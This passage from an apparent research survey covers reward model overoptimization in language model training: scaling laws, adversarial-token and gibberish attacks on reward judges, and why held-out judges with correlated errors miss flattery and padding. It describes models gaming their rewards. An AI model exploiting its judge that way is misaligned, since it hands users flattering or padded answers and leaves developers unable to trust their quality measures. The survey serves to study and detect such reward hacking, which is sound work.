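where a and b depend on the judge. Both curves start at zero, rise and then fall. For best-of-n selection, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, that happens at about 7.4 times. The best-of-n formula, which they had fitted with n up to 1,000, also predicted results up to n = 60,000.

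If the true values and the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, the expected true value would always rise with the score, though by less than the score itself. The fall in true value means that the errors follow some other pattern, perhaps because they grow as the answers become more unusual. Larger judges and more training data reduced the problem. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, but Liu and colleagues found that it did more than that for images.

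Later work found the same curve without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to models trained directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts as the true value. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have worsened it, so length can't have been the only exploit.

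Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the judge learns from M comparisons, the KL divergence is at most K, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt, then

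expected gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. More data help very slowly, because doubling a gain limited by data requires raising M to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The independence assumption is severe. It means that a comparison provides no information about answers outside it, whereas real judges generalise. Even so, a law of this form fitted the experimental results closely (R² of 97% to 99%). In those experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As in the 2022 study, the "true" value came from a model, so any errors the model shares with people's hasty judgments count as quality.

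### Where the comparison with images weakens

An image judge's gradient shows how to change every pixel slightly, but a word can only be swapped for another word. Tiwari and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding material to flawed solutions. Against the small Skywork judge, adding one freely adjustable vector, which corresponds to no real token, raised the reward substantially. One real token raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289, while 100 tokens raised it to 0.954. Against a larger version of the judge, the best result with real tokens was 0.352. Yet the gibberish attack beat judges of about that size without using gradients, so discrete text makes exploits harder to find but doesn't eliminate them.

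Off-manifold exploits are also easier to see in text than in images. Readers recognise gibberish, whereas adversarial noise in a picture can be too faint to notice. These exploits are most dangerous when nobody reads the outputs during training.

Some language tasks also have answers that a program can check. In *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) surveys rewards from fixed rules or from tools such as compilers, and notes that they tend to be specific to one task. A program that compares the final number with the known solution would have given no reward to the model that only announced it would solve the problem. But such a program can't check whether medical advice is relevant or needlessly alarming. Image generation has partial equivalents, such as counting turtles, which usually relies on another learned model. The comparison with images is therefore closest for open-ended writing and advice.

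### Why a second judge may not help

A filter for strange-looking text would catch the gibberish but miss the long medical answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes flattery, self-praise and padding as hard to detect from a model's outputs during training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a longer, more flattering answer can seem more helpful even to a careful reader, so reading a sample of outputs may not be enough either.

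The usual safeguard is a held-out judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for instance, scores each answer with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a large gap between the two scores as a sign of reward hacking. The paper warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth. As with GARDO's comparison of image judges, this gap won't reveal errors that both judges share.

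Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If k judges have errors of equal variance s², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

s² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With ρ = 0.5, three judges reduce the variance by a third, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. Judges trained on similar preferences probably have correlated errors, since they learn the same raters' biases.

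The rubric study offers some evidence of shared errors. The weak verifier wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both verifiers made each kind of mistake in nearly the same proportions. For example, both accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement or merely touched on the right topic. Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out that their panel shares such weaknesses, and their count would miss any mistake that even one panel member also made.

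They also tried a check that needs no second judge. It measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when it can see the rubric. With the weak verifier, this resemblance stopped growing at about the point where the panel's rubric scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. With the strong verifier, it kept growing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. The check can't detect problems the rubric leaves out, because it only measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric.

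In that study, the three panel models rated the trained model favorably when they followed the rubric but unfavorably when they judged the whole answer. Changing the judges without changing the question had not exposed the problem. A developer can therefore have held-out judges assess something the training reward didn't measure, such as how many claims in an answer are false. Someone still has to check the claims, because a judge swayed by confident prose may miss false ones.
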